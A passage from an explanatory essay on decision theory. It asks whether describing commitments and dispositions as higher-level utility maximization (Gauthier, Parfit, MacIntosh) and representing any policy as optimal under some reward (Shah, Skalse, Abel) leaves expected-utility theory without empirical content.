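# Does treating commitment as higher-level maximization make expected-utility theory unfalsifiable?

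## What does it mean to say that a committed agent still maximizes utility?

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics and philosophy. On this account, an agent assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Philosophers mostly use the theory to work out how an agent ought to choose. Economists also use it to predict what people and firms will choose.

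Commitments are a problem for both uses. Someone who repays a loan that no court could enforce gives up money. But lenders lend to people they know will repay anyway, so she may die richer than a neighbour who defaulted whenever he could get away with it. Defenders of the theory can reply that she still maximized, at a higher level, because she had the most profitable general way of behaving and repaying was part of it. Critics answer that one can describe any way of behaving like this, even a ruinous one, so the description makes no predictions. Much of the philosophical argument goes back to David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986), in which he tried to show that self-interested agents have reason to keep their agreements even when they would gain by breaking them.

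Utility is a measure of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses an example with three holidays. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To find out how far up her scale Bangkok lies, we can offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and vary the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. Suppose this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, the lottery's expected utility is the weighted sum 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, so Bangkok's utility is also 3/4. The end points are arbitrary (1 and 5 would put Bangkok at 4). The procedure doesn't limit what a person may prefer, so someone who would rather keep a promise than have a thousand dollars can also be given a utility function.

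Some economists treat a preference as only a pattern of choice, but most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, take it to be a judgement that explains the choice. If a preference is only a pattern of choice, then saying of a single occasion that "she chose what she preferred" adds nothing to saying that "she chose it".

A *history* is the full sequence of observations and actions up to a given moment, and a *policy* is a rule that fixes what an agent does after every possible history. A policy is the formal counterpart of what philosophers call a disposition, and *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization* (Dean, 1997) makes the same translation. *Material payoff* is a quantity that an observer can fix and measure independently of the agent's choices, such as money, resources or offspring. A policy is a *commitment* if it prescribes some acts that would not be best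 for the agent's material payoff if the agent chose afresh at that moment. The *empirical content* of a claim is the set of possible observations that the claim rules out. For example, "It will rain in Leeds tomorrow" rules out a dry day there, but "It will rain in Leeds tomorrow or it won't" has no empirical content because it rules out nothing.

### One agent, four descriptions

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once, independently, whether to cooperate or defect. These are one player's material payoffs; the other player's are symmetric.

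| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2/3 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 1 | 1/3 |

A player gets 1/3 more by defecting than by cooperating, whether the partner cooperates (1 instead of 2/3) or defects (1/3 instead of 0). So two players who each choose the act with the higher payoff get 1/3 each, when they could have had 2/3 each by both cooperating.

Suppose an agent cooperates with partners it recognizes as conditional cooperators like itself and defects against everyone else. Suppose also, for the moment, that players can read each other's policies without error. When two such agents meet, both cooperate and each receives 2/3. We can describe what the agent has done in at least four ways.

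*The agent failed to maximize.* Its partner was going to cooperate, so it could have got 1 by defecting, but it cooperated and got 2/3. This agent is a counterexample to the theory that agents maximize material payoff with every act. That theory has plenty of empirical content, and it is refuted if a player who understands the payoffs cooperates in a real one-shot dilemma.

*Its policy maximized material payoff.* On this payoff-restricted reading, we compare whole policies by a payoff named in advance. An agent that always defects gets 1/3 from everyone, because conditional cooperators anticipate its defection and defect too. A conditional cooperator gets 2/3 from its own kind and 1/3 from defectors. If a share *r* of the population cooperates conditionally and the rest always defect, a conditional cooperator averages 1/3 + *r*/3, compared with 1/3 for a defector. The claim would be false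 of an agent that cooperated with known defectors and got 0 from them. It would also be false of the conditional cooperator if defectors could disguise themselves well enough to collect 1 from it repeatedly.

*It maximized a changed utility, act by act.* Perhaps the agent cares about keeping faith with other conditional cooperators, and doing so is worth *k* to it in payoff units. Cooperating with such a partner then yields 2/3 + *k* or 0 + *k*, depending on what the partner does, while defecting yields 1 or 1/3. If *k* is above 1/3, cooperation is the better act in both cases. This description doesn't need to mention policies, since the agent is doing what it most wants. How much content the description has depends on where *k* comes from. If an observer infers *k* afresh from each act of cooperation, it will always be large enough to explain the act. If the observer fixes *k* beforehand,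 say at 0.4, then the agent should defect once the gain from defecting rises above 0.4, and the observer can check whether it does.

On the unrestricted reading, the claim is that the agent's policy *maximized some utility function or other*, with no payoff named in advance and no limit on the choice of function. Such a function always exists, because we can assign 1 to whatever the policy prescribes and 0 to everything else. The same construction works for an agent that always defects, one that cooperates only with known defectors, and one that cooperates on Tuesdays, so the claim rules out no behaviour.

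The complaint about unfalsifiability works against the unrestricted reading but does not apply to the payoff-restricted reading, which defenders of higher-level maximization tend to argue for. Gauthier is the clearest example. Duncan MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* (1989) presents him as arguing that agents who keep agreements with like-minded agents do better than agents who do not, measured by the preferences both had at the start. Gauthier writes that he has "not appealed to any affective disposition", so he is not assuming that the agent enjoys being fair. He also denies that his agent is really an ordinary maximizer.

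Gauthier officially measures utility by the satisfaction of an agent's considered preferences, not by money. Derek Parfit notes in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that such preferences could be as crazy as one can imagine. Gauthier's claim still has content because he first fixes the agent's preferences, then holds them constant while asking which disposition serves them best. A defender who instead infers the preferences from the agent's behaviour afterwards has switched from the payoff-restricted reading to the unrestricted one, perhaps without noticing.

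### From useful dispositions to rational acts

Gauthier wanted to show that cooperating is itself rational, even when defecting would pay 1, and not only that conditional cooperation pays. He distinguishes a "straightforward maximizer", who takes the best-paying act every time, from a "constrained maximizer", who cooperates with others disposed to do the same. The constrained maximizer does better, so it is rational to have that disposition. If the disposition is rational, so are the acts that express it. Gauthier therefore describes practical rationality as "utility-maximization at the level of dispositions to choose".

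The argument depends mainly on its last step, from disposition to act. Stephen Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, calls this step the Inheritance Principle, because the act inherits its rationality from the disposition that produces it.

Parfit thinks the principle is false because it can be rational to acquire a disposition that is in one's interest, yet irrational to act on it. He imagines two people on a desert island who can each tell what the other is disposed to do. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb in order to enslave the other. The victim's only defence is to become someone who ignores threats, and to let the bomber see this. After he does so, the bomber has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Acquiring the disposition was sensible, so on Gauthier's original view it is rational for the victim to refuse to hand over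 the coconut, even though he will die.

Gauthier at one time accepted this. Later he required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better, which the fatal threat seems to remove. Parfit then changes the story so that ignoring threats saved the man's life some years ago, and on balance the disposition has done him good. On the revised view, it is still rational for him to refuse. Gauthier could retreat again and hold that an act is rational only while *having* the disposition is, at that moment, making one's life go better. That would avoid the coconut problem, but he would have to give up the conclusion he cared about most. When the time comes to keep a promise that one could break quickly and in secret, being trustworthy has usually already brought its benefits. In the example, once the partner's cooperation is assured, the disposition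 loses its owner 1/3 in utility.

Parfit has another case, adapted from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily and visibly insane, so that threats won't work on him. While drugged, he burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The robber saw him take the drug and is already convinced, so the burning achieves nothing. But it results from an advantageous disposition, so on Gauthier's view it is rational. Parfit finds this very hard to believe, and it is hard to disagree with him.

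Dean defends Gauthier by pointing out that the hard cases for constrained maximization arise only when somebody has made a mistake. An agent can exploit a cooperative partner only if the partner has misread its policy, and the fatal threat results from a lapse by the bomber. Straightforward maximizers, by contrast, end up with 1/3 each even when both have read the situation perfectly. Dean also answers an argument that Parfit takes from Shelly Kagan. If the ordinary self-interest theory is true, then Gauthier's theory, which conflicts with it, is false; if the ordinary theory is false, its recommendation of Gauthier's theory counts for nothing. Dean replies that the two theories give the same advice wherever the agent's choice is the only thing that varies, and that choosing a policy can be a choice of that kind. The ordinary theory could then be right about which policy to choose without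 being right about everything. Dean allows that this leaves open the more general question of why it should count against a theory of rational action that people who follow it do badly.

Gauthier continued to revise his view. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) starts from the aim that one's life go as well as possible, and treats the idea that this aim bears directly on each separate act as merely a natural assumption. On the new view, as MacIntosh (2022) summarizes it, an agent should not carry out an intention if it expects to end up worse off by doing so than if it had never had the intention. Keeping the agreement in the example passes this test because it leaves the agent with 2/3, whereas without the intention it would have had 1/3. Carrying out a costly threat that has failed to deter anyone does not pass, since the agent would have done better never to have intended it. The test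 improves on the earlier view by separating promises from threats, but it does not obviously resolve the island case. If the man would have died years ago without his disposition, then refusing the coconut does not leave his life worse than if he had never had it, so the test does not forbid the refusal.

### A commitment as a change of preference

MacIntosh instead asks what a disposition to cooperate consists in. It might be a mechanism, such as a hypnotic compulsion, a strong habit or a hard-wired trait, that makes the agent cooperate whatever it wants at the time. The agent then does cooperate, but hardly by free and rational choice, since it has rationally arranged to behave irrationally. Or the disposition might be a new preference for cooperating with the right sort of partner. The choice is then free and rational, but it is not constrained, because the agent is maximizing in the ordinary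 way. MacIntosh concludes that the choice Gauthier describes cannot be both voluntary and constrained.

MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, adds that the Inheritance Principle, even if true, would not lead to cooperation. Before the partner chooses, the best disposition to have is the cooperative one. After the partner has chosen, its only remaining effect is to give its owner a payoff of 2/3 instead of 1. The best disposition is then to defect, so by Gauthier's own principle defecting is rational. Making the cooperative disposition irrevocable would guarantee cooperation, but the principle would still require the agent to revoke it, which would be impossible.

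Dean replies that nothing relevant has changed. The agent chose the policy as the best one for a certain situation, and that situation has now arrived. Dean thinks it would be perverse to hold that its arrival makes the best policy wrong. A relevant change would be people becoming much harder to read, in which case straightforward maximization might become the correct policy. Both parties have their arithmetic right. Cooperation is better by 2/3 to 1/3 if the comparison is made before the partner chooses, but defection is better by 1 to 2/3 if it is made afterwards. They disagree about which comparison should determine whether the act is rational, and the payoffs alone can't settle that.

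MacIntosh's own solution is the third of the four descriptions above, the one with the changed utility. The agent comes to value the act of cooperating with partners whose preferences have a suitable structure, while still preferring to defect against cheats and against people who cooperate with everyone. Merely swapping its top two outcomes, so that it ranks mutual cooperation above exploiting a cooperator, would not be enough. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 1, exploiting a cooperator 2/3, mutual defection 1/3 and being exploited 0, and let *p* be the chance that the partner cooperates. Cooperating is then worth *p* and defecting 1/3 + *p*/3, which are equal at *p* = 1/2, so two such agents choosing in secret have no particular reason to cooperate. (MacIntosh gets the same tie on a scale of 40, 30, 20 and 10, with 25 on each side.) Nor can each agent simply prefer to cooperate provided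 that the other prefers to, because then neither yet prefers anything. Adopting the preferences MacIntosh proposes is the best move by the old preferences, and cooperating is the best move by the new ones, so the agent maximizes utility both times without constraining itself. The payoffs in money stay the same, but given their new preferences, the two players are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

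Jordan Howard Sobel (1987), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, objects that a preference is not rational just because it is useful to have. He holds that a preference is rational if it would survive full reflection on its object, leaving aside what one gains by having it. A person might rationally want wealth even if she were sure that only people who do not want it ever get it. This objection resembles Parfit's complaint about dispositions, but it concerns the preferences behind them. It counts against the claim that the new preferences are rational, but leaves open whether agents acquire them.

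In the last third of his paper, which matters more for the question of falsifiability, MacIntosh considers beings with no preferences at all, governed by rules or brute dispositions. He argues that they too act rationally only if they act on the overall balance of whatever ordered attitudes they have. Every conclusive reason for action then takes the form of maximization. This comes close to the unrestricted reading. If any consistent ordering of dispositions will do, then the conditional cooperator and the habitual defector both maximize, because each acts as it is disposed to act. The view avoids being empty because MacIntosh assumes, almost in passing, that one can identify an agent's preferences and beliefs independently of any given piece of behaviour. Without this assumption, nothing could count as failing to act on the balance of one's preferences, which MacIntosh grants that people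 sometimes do.

### Whether the act is rational and whether it will happen

Parfit says explicitly that the ordinary self-interest theory and Gauthier's theory agree about which dispositions to acquire. On both, an agent should make itself trustworthy if it can and would profit by it. They disagree only about whether the agent acts rationally when it later keeps its word, so little of the dispute is about what agents will do. Darwall traces the disagreement to two ways of building a theory of rationality. Parfit starts from an aim, that one's life go as well as possible, and judges acts and dispositions separately by that aim, so there is no reason to expect the two verdicts to match. Gauthier starts, at least some of the time, from a picture of the fully rational person and derives from it what it is rational to do.

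Gauthier and Parfit could agree on a complete record of ten thousand one-shot dilemmas, including the payoffs, what each player knew about the other, and what each player did, and still disagree about whether the cooperators had acted rationally. The payoff-restricted reading, by contrast, would be false of those players if the record showed that conditional cooperators received lower payoffs on average than those who always defected, whatever anyone thought about rationality. Sobel likewise sets aside whether constrained maximization is rational and asks whether it has the greater expected utility. He argues that Gauthier's general proof that it does is unsound.

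The dispute about rationality bears on prediction in one way: people's beliefs about what is rational may limit which intentions they can form. Writing about nuclear deterrence, Gauthier claimed that people who believed retaliation to be irrational would be unable to intend to retaliate. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle raises a similar problem. Someone offers a large prize for intending tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, and pays whether or not the toxin is drunk. It seems that a person who sees no reason to drink tomorrow cannot form the intention tonight. One proposed solution is that a rational intention makes the drinking rational too, but Levy argues against this in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*. If Gauthier is right about the psychology, people's opinions about rationality affect which commitments they can make, and this should show in their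 behaviour. Parfit doubts that the claim holds without exception, since the drug in the robbery works whatever its taker believes, but he grants that a person might find it harder to become disposed to do what she thinks irrational. Even then, the belief would have this effect whether or not it was true, so a town convinced by Parfit might contain fewer sincere promisers than a town convinced by Gauthier even if Parfit were right.

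## Can every disposition be represented as maximizing some utility function?

The best-known argument that every policy maximizes some utility function, which would make the unrestricted reading empty, is in AI researcher Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. Shah was responding to the view that a sufficiently intelligent AI system must pursue goals simply because it would choose coherently. Researchers still dispute what his result means for advanced AI, but the construction applies to any agent.

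### Turning a policy into a utility function

Suppose we know an agent's entire policy. For every history *h* and every action *a* available after it, let *U*(*h*, *a*) be 1 if the policy would take *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise. The agent's total utility is the sum of these values over all the steps of its life. The agent gets 1 at every step where it follows the policy and 0 at any step where it departs from it, so the policy maximizes total utility and any departure lowers it.

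Suppose an agent plays one prisoner's dilemma a day and cooperates only on Tuesdays. We can build a *U* from its policy that gives one point for each day's action that matches the policy. Over a week, the agent's own policy scores 7, defecting every day scores 6, and cooperating every day scores 1. The dilemma's material payoffs don't affect these scores. If the agent turned out to cooperate on Wednesdays instead, we would build another *U* that fit just as well.

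*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, by the research group AI Impacts, similarly argues that whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that ranks that history above every other. This argument concerns a single record of behaviour, while Shah's covers the agent's whole policy, including what it would have done that week if its partners had behaved differently. So even truthful answers to every question of the form "what would you do if ...?" could not refute the unrestricted reading.

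### Departures that prolong the game

Adding up the scores gives the wrong result when an agent's choices affect how many steps it gets. Someone who co-wrote an earlier paper with the same construction pointed this out in a comment on Shah's essay. Suppose a card player who keeps her promises has promised to leave the table after one hand. If she stayed, she would play five more hands, and her policy for that case is to fold every time. Leaving scores 1 and ends the game for her. Breaking the promise by staying scores 0, but each of the five folds conforms to her policy and scores 1, so she ends with 5. The *U* we built from her policy therefore assigns more utility to violating that policy than to following it.

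The remedy is to keep the utility at 0 on all later steps once the agent has departed from her disposition. Staying then scores 0 however often she folds, and leaving scores 1. The original version works unchanged when the same number of steps remains whatever she does. Discounting later steps can also help, but only if the discount is steep. If each step counts half as much as the one before, the five folds total 31/32, slightly less than the 1 for leaving. If each step counts nine-tenths as much, they total about 3.7, so staying scores higher.

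The correction introduces a small problem. Once the player has stayed, everything she does scores 0, so folding scores no better than betting her house, even though her policy was to fold. The corrected function therefore picks out what she does only as long as she keeps to her policy. We can avoid this by adding nothing for conforming and subtracting 1 for each departure.

| | Leaves as promised | Stays, then folds five times |
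|---|---|---|
| **Original *U*** | 1 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| **Corrected *U*** | 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| **Charge of 1 per departure** | 0 | −1 + 0 = −1 |

With charges, a player who stays and then makes one reckless bet scores −2, so folding is still her best option after the lapse.

### Any policy, in any environment

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses charges of this kind to prove a general result in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards. The field usually models an environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the probability of starting in each state, a reward function, and a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. A *Markov reward* depends only on the current step (the state,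 the action and the state that follows), so it is a narrower kind of utility function than Shah's, which can depend on the whole past.

Their Proposition 3 is that every policy in any such environment is optimal under some reward function. They prove this by setting the reward to 0 for any action that the policy has some chance of taking in the current state, and to −1 for every other action. No reward is positive, so no policy can total more than 0, and this policy totals exactly 0. The proof uses no facts about the environment. The policies and rewards here depend only on the current state, but Jan Leike and colleagues had already established the counterpart for policies and rewards that depend on history.

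### Best, or tied for best

Optimality alone is a weak property. If we assign a utility of 5 to everything, every policy is optimal. The same policy can thus maximize many different functions, which makes it hard to infer preferences from behaviour (Armstrong and Mindermann study the further difficulty of separating an agent's preferences from its way of planning). A defender of expected-utility theory might therefore require a function under which the agent's policy is the *only* optimum.

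For deterministic policies, which prescribe one action in each state, the stronger requirement makes almost no difference. Any other policy takes a different action in some state and receives a penalty for it, so Skalse and colleagues conclude that a deterministic policy is the only optimal one under their reward.

That needs a qualification about states the agent never reaches. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes two policies that act alike in the starting state and differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. No reward can give one a higher value from the start than the other, because rewards in a state the agent never visits don't count toward its total. So a policy can be the only optimum when we compare how policies would do from every state, yet tie with others when we compare totals from the start. Commitments often have this structure.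 A country that would retaliate and a country that is bluffing behave identically as long as nobody attacks, so they receive the same total reward. These ties don't restore the theory's empirical content, because the tied policies never differ in anything an observer would see.

Policies that randomize are an exception. Suppose someone plays rock, paper and scissors with a probability of one third each. Skalse's reward is 0 for all three throws, so her policy is optimal, but so is always playing rock. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal* (2024) shows that no Markov reward makes the even mixture the unique optimum. The mixture's value is the average of the values of the three throws, so it can match the best throw only if all three are equally good. In that case, playing any one of them every time is just as good as mixing. The same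 is true when utility depends on whole histories, because expected utility is still an average.

We can therefore describe the player as maximizing utility only if we also describe her as indifferent between the throws, and then the maximizing doesn't explain why she plays each of them a third of the time. (We could assign 1 to the act of mixing evenly and 0 to anything else. But then the probabilities themselves would become the prize, and averaging over outcomes would have no work left to do.)

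The post *a simple toy coherence theorem* lets utility depend only on the state of the world at some final time. Under that limit, requiring a utility function that isn't constant excludes some deterministic policies. Suppose that every state is reachable at every step, and that the agent always stays where it is. For this policy to be optimal, A must have at least as much utility as B, because the agent stays in A when it could move to B. B must also have at least as much utility as A, because the agent stays in B when it starts there. The same holds for every pair of states, so the policy is optimal only if the utility function is constant. If rewards can instead be given at each step, they can represent this agent by being lower for moving than for staying.

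### Rankings and lotteries

A single policy gives us very little to test expected-utility theory on, because it shows only which option ranks highest. The theory ranks all the acts open to an agent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains.

Shah raises the worry that his construction deprives the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem of content. According to the theorem, if someone's preferences among lotteries satisfy a few axioms, then some utility function represents her as maximizing its expected value. Shah answers that most of the axioms concern lotteries, and his set-up contains none. The policy leads to one definite history, and we only see the agent choose that history over others. Without chance, the axioms require little more than transitive preferences (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C), and we can always meet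 that requirement by ranking the chosen history first.

Preferences between lotteries are harder to represent. The traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If we know only that she always flies to Cardiff, countless utility functions fit. But suppose she prefers a 4/5 chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, to Bangkok for certain. If Cardiff is worth 1 and Amsterdam 0, then Bangkok must be worth less than 4/5. A 1/2 chance of Bangkok, with Amsterdam otherwise, is then worth less than 2/5, so she should prefer a 2/5 chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. If she prefers the 1/2 chance of Bangkok instead, no assignment of utilities to the three cities fits both choices.

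### Four policies in a two-state world

Rankings of policies can be impossible in the same way. Skalse and colleagues give an example with two states, 0 and 1. The agent starts in either state with equal probability and chooses at each step which state to be in next. Each step counts half as much as the one before. The agent has four deterministic policies. It can *settle at 0*, moving there if necessary and then staying, or *settle at 1* in the same way. It can also *stay put* wherever it starts, or *swap* states at every step.

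We can strictly rank four policies in 24 ways. Half of these are mirror images of the other half, so we can assume that settling at 0 is worse than settling at 1, which leaves 12. Skalse and colleagues found by computer that a Markov reward can produce only six of these 12.

The reason becomes visible if we count how often each policy makes each move, with later moves counting for less.

| | Stay at 0 | Move from 0 to 1 | Move from 1 to 0 | Stay at 1 |
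|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Settle at 0** | 3/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Settle at 1** | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 3/2 |
| **Stay put** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Swap** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For the top row, suppose the agent settles at 0. If it starts at 0, it stays at every step, which counts as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2. If it starts at 1, it moves once, which counts as 1, and then stays at 0, which counts as 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 1. Averaging over the coin toss gives 3/2 for staying at 0 and 1/2 for moving to 0.

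To find the value *V* of a policy, we multiply each entry in its row by the reward for that move and add the results. The top two rows added together equal one and a half times the third row plus half the fourth. So whatever the rewards are,

*V*(settle at 0) + *V*(settle at 1) = 3/2 × *V*(stay put) + 1/2 × *V*(swap).

The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, so let settling at 0 be worth 0 and settling at 1 be worth 1. The right-hand side must then equal 1. It would exceed 2 if staying put and swapping were both worth more than 1, and it would be negative if both were worth less than 0. Each case covers two orderings, so this excludes four. If staying put is worth more than 1, swapping must be worth less than −1, and if staying put is worth less than 0, swapping must be worth more than 2. Swapping can't fall between the two settling policies in either case, which accounts for the other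 two impossible orderings.

By Proposition 3, each of the four policies still ranks highest under some reward, so watching an agent follow one of them cannot give us evidence against its having a Markov reward. But suppose we ask the agent to choose between the policies two at a time, and its choices rank them, from best to worst, as swapping, staying put, settling at 1, and settling at 0. Then no Markov reward on these two states represents its preferences.

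A utility function over whole histories gets around the equation. Only the swapping policy produces endless alternation, so such a function can value alternation at anything we please, and all 24 orderings become possible. But even these functions can't produce every ranking once we add a fifth policy, which moves once and then stays for good. If the agent starts at 0, moving once produces the same history as settling at 1. If it starts at 1, moving once produces the same history as settling at 0. Staying put accounts for the two other histories that the settling policies can produce. Since the start is a coin toss,

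*V*(settle at 0) + *V*(settle at 1) = *V*(stay put) + *V*(move once).

So no utility function over histories ranks both staying put and moving once above both settling policies. The constraint comes from the coin toss, because if the agent always started in the same state, staying put would produce the same history as settling there.

### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Abel and colleagues study such limits more generally by testing the "reward hypothesis", the idea that we can treat every goal or purpose as the maximization of expected total reward. Many researchers in reinforcement learning accept it. The paper considers three ways of specifying what an agent should do: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions of a fixed length). A reward captures a set of acceptable policies if all of them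 are optimal and no others are. For each kind of task, they prove that there are cases no Markov reward captures.

One of their examples is a grid on which the agent should always move in the same direction, no matter which. If moving left everywhere and moving up everywhere are both optimal, then left and up are both optimal actions in any square that both policies pass through. An agent that picks between them afresh in each such square does equally well, although it zigzags. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal* gives the exact condition. A set of policies is the full set of optima for some Markov reward only if we can list permitted actions for each state so that the set contains exactly the policies that keep to the lists. "Always the same direction" fails because it links what the agent may do in one square to what it does in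 another. Many conventions have the same form, such as keeping to one side of the road, whichever side it is.

The smallest case has two states and two actions, and the task is to take a different action in each state. There are two ways to do this, and any reward that makes both optimal also makes it optimal to take the same action in both states.

Abel and colleagues distinguish rewards that make the acceptable policies equally good from rewards that only make them better than the rest. Some tasks can be expressed only by the second kind. Suppose that in the same two states the agent may do anything except take the second action in both. No reward makes exactly the three acceptable policies optimal, but if the second action earns less reward than the first in both states, all three do better than the forbidden one.

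These failures also occur outside contrived examples. For each setting they tried, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could capture only some of the sets, and they captured fewer as the policies in a set became less alike. The problem remains even if the designer can also choose the discount factor or how actions lead from state to state. An efficient algorithm based on linear programming can either find a suitable reward or determine that none exists. Given an environment and a ranking of policies, we can therefore check the claim that an agent with that ranking has a Markov reward.

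Another of their theorems shows that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments with the same states and actions, yet have none that suits all of them. An observer who must use one function throughout can therefore run into contradictions that choosing a new function for each environment would avoid. This problem does not arise for a single deterministic policy. The penalties in Skalse's proof depend only on the state and the action, so one reward function makes the policy optimal in every environment.

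How much these theorems exclude depends on what we count as a state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points to later work that removes the two-state counterexample by constructing a richer state. Similarly, if the state in the grid example includes the direction of the agent's last move, a penalty for changing direction captures the task. Allowing several rewards at once also makes more tasks expressible. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markov reward to single out a set of policies, and shows that a reward with several components can single out every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies.

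A single policy needs no such enrichment. Every deterministic policy maximizes some utility function over histories, and any policy that would ever visibly act differently scores lower on that function. Every randomizing policy also maximizes some such function, though other policies tie with it. Therefore, if the utility function is unrestricted, the claim that a single observed policy maximizes utility rules out no policy.

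## Does this make expected-utility theory unfalsifiable?

If some utility function fits whatever an agent does, it may seem that nothing could count against expected-utility theory. Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, argues for a similar conclusion. He distinguishes the claim that people maximize payoffs, which he thinks is false, from the claim that they maximize utility, which he thinks might also be false, though nobody could ever show it.

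### From payoffs to utility

Hodgson uses "payoff" to mean an explicit reward, usually money, whose expected worth the players and the experimenter all know. That makes payoff maximization testable, and one common test is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or refuses, in which case both get nothing. A responder who wanted only money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. In experiments players often behave differently, and studies by Joseph Henrich and colleagues found that play varied considerably between cultures.

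The refusals are better evidence against payoff maximization than the generous offers are. A greedy proposer may offer half because he expects a low offer to fail, but a responder who refuses a positive sum gives up money whatever he believes about the proposer. But a refusal is evidence only against maximizing payoff act by act. If proposers could see in advance that someone refused low offers, they might offer him more, and he could earn more overall by refusing them. Some economists still defend payoff maximization as an approximation that holds when the stakes are large and players have had time to learn. Hodgson grants that the results of some field experiments are closer to payoff maximization than laboratory results are.

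His next premise is that utility, unlike money, is unobservable. If a responder turns down money, we can say that he got more utility from standing up for fairness. Hodgson also mentions people who prefer $10 for certain to a 2% chance of $1,000, although the gamble is worth $20 on average. He suggests that we could explain this by adding a dislike of risky long shots. The theory can accommodate this choice without that addition. If utility is the square root of money, the $10 has a utility of about 3.2 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.6.

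Hodgson concludes that no choice, or series of choices, can refute utility maximization, because circumstances never repeat exactly. Suppose a traveller seems inconsistent, picking Cardiff over Bangkok, Bangkok over Amsterdam, and Amsterdam over Cardiff. We can write her utility as *U* = *f*(*X*, *E*), where *X* is what she gets and *E* is everything else about the situation. Even if *f* never changes, *E* always does, if only because time has passed. The Amsterdam she rejected on Monday may differ from the Amsterdam she chose on Tuesday, so her choices need not form a cycle.

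He does not call the claim that people maximize utility a tautology. "A triangle has three sides" is true by definition, but it is conceivable that some people maximize nothing, even though we couldn't establish this by watching them. Nor does he think unfalsifiable claims are worthless, since scientists rely on some, such as the principle that every event has a cause. He objects that utility maximization explains too little about human behavior because it fits other organisms equally well. Economists have applied it to rats, and one of them, Gordon Tullock, to organisms from bacteria to bears.

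### Can evidence refute a claim about something unobserved?

Lawrence Boland, another economist, had argued in 1981 that the maximization hypothesis is irrefutable because of its logical form. He stated it as "For all decision makers there is something they maximize". Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999) set out his reasoning in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*. We can't verify a claim about all decision makers, because there is no end to them and the next might be an exception. We also can't refute the claim that a person maximizes something, because there is no end to the things she might be maximizing. Boland concluded that it is futile to offer evidence against the hypothesis.

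Dasgupta and colleagues answer with a deliberately silly claim of the same form: everyone who grew up outside a clinic spent their first year breathing some air pollutant that makes anyone exposed to it that early completely bald by 25. There may be infinitely many pollutants to check, but a single thirty-year-old with hair who grew up outside a clinic refutes the claim.

Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, points out that utility theory itself provides a better counterexample. Suppose we claim that for every consumer there is a function that represents her preferences, and that we read these preferences off her choices. For the traveller with the circular choices, this function would have to give Cardiff a higher number than Bangkok, Bangkok a higher number than Amsterdam, and Amsterdam a higher number than Cardiff. Cardiff's number would then be higher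 than itself. The cycle rules out every function at once, so we don't need to search through infinitely many of them, and it doesn't help Boland's side to suggest that she might be maximizing some other one.

Mongin discusses an example from Herbert Simon that shows why it matters whether an unmeasured quantity must stay the same across observations. Suppose two quantities, *x* and *y*, can be measured and a third, *k*, cannot. "There is a *k* such that *y* = *kx* in every observation" is easy to refute. If *y* is 2 when *x* is 1, and 5 when *x* is 2, then no *k* fits both. "For every observation there is a *k* such that *y* = *kx*" fits these data, because *k* can be 2 the first time and 2.5 the second. Mongin calls this version rather absurd as a scientific theory. Yet it has the same form as an explanation that assigns keeping faith, for each act of cooperation, whatever value is large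 enough to produce that act.

So Hodgson's premise that utility is unobservable does not establish his conclusion. A theory with an unobserved quantity can still be testable if the same quantity has to account for many observations. However, Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya observe in *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* that most economic theories combine falsifiable claims with claims that may not be falsifiable, and they use utility theory as their example. The assumption that preferences are continuous is unfalsifiable because no finite number of choices can conflict with it.

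### What counts as the same option?

The traveller's cycle refutes the theory only if Amsterdam is the same option each time, but Hodgson denies that it is. Two examples from the economist Amartya Sen show that this kind of denial is sometimes right, even if it can sound like a quibble about Monday and Tuesday. Baccelli and Mongin (2021) discuss both examples in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*

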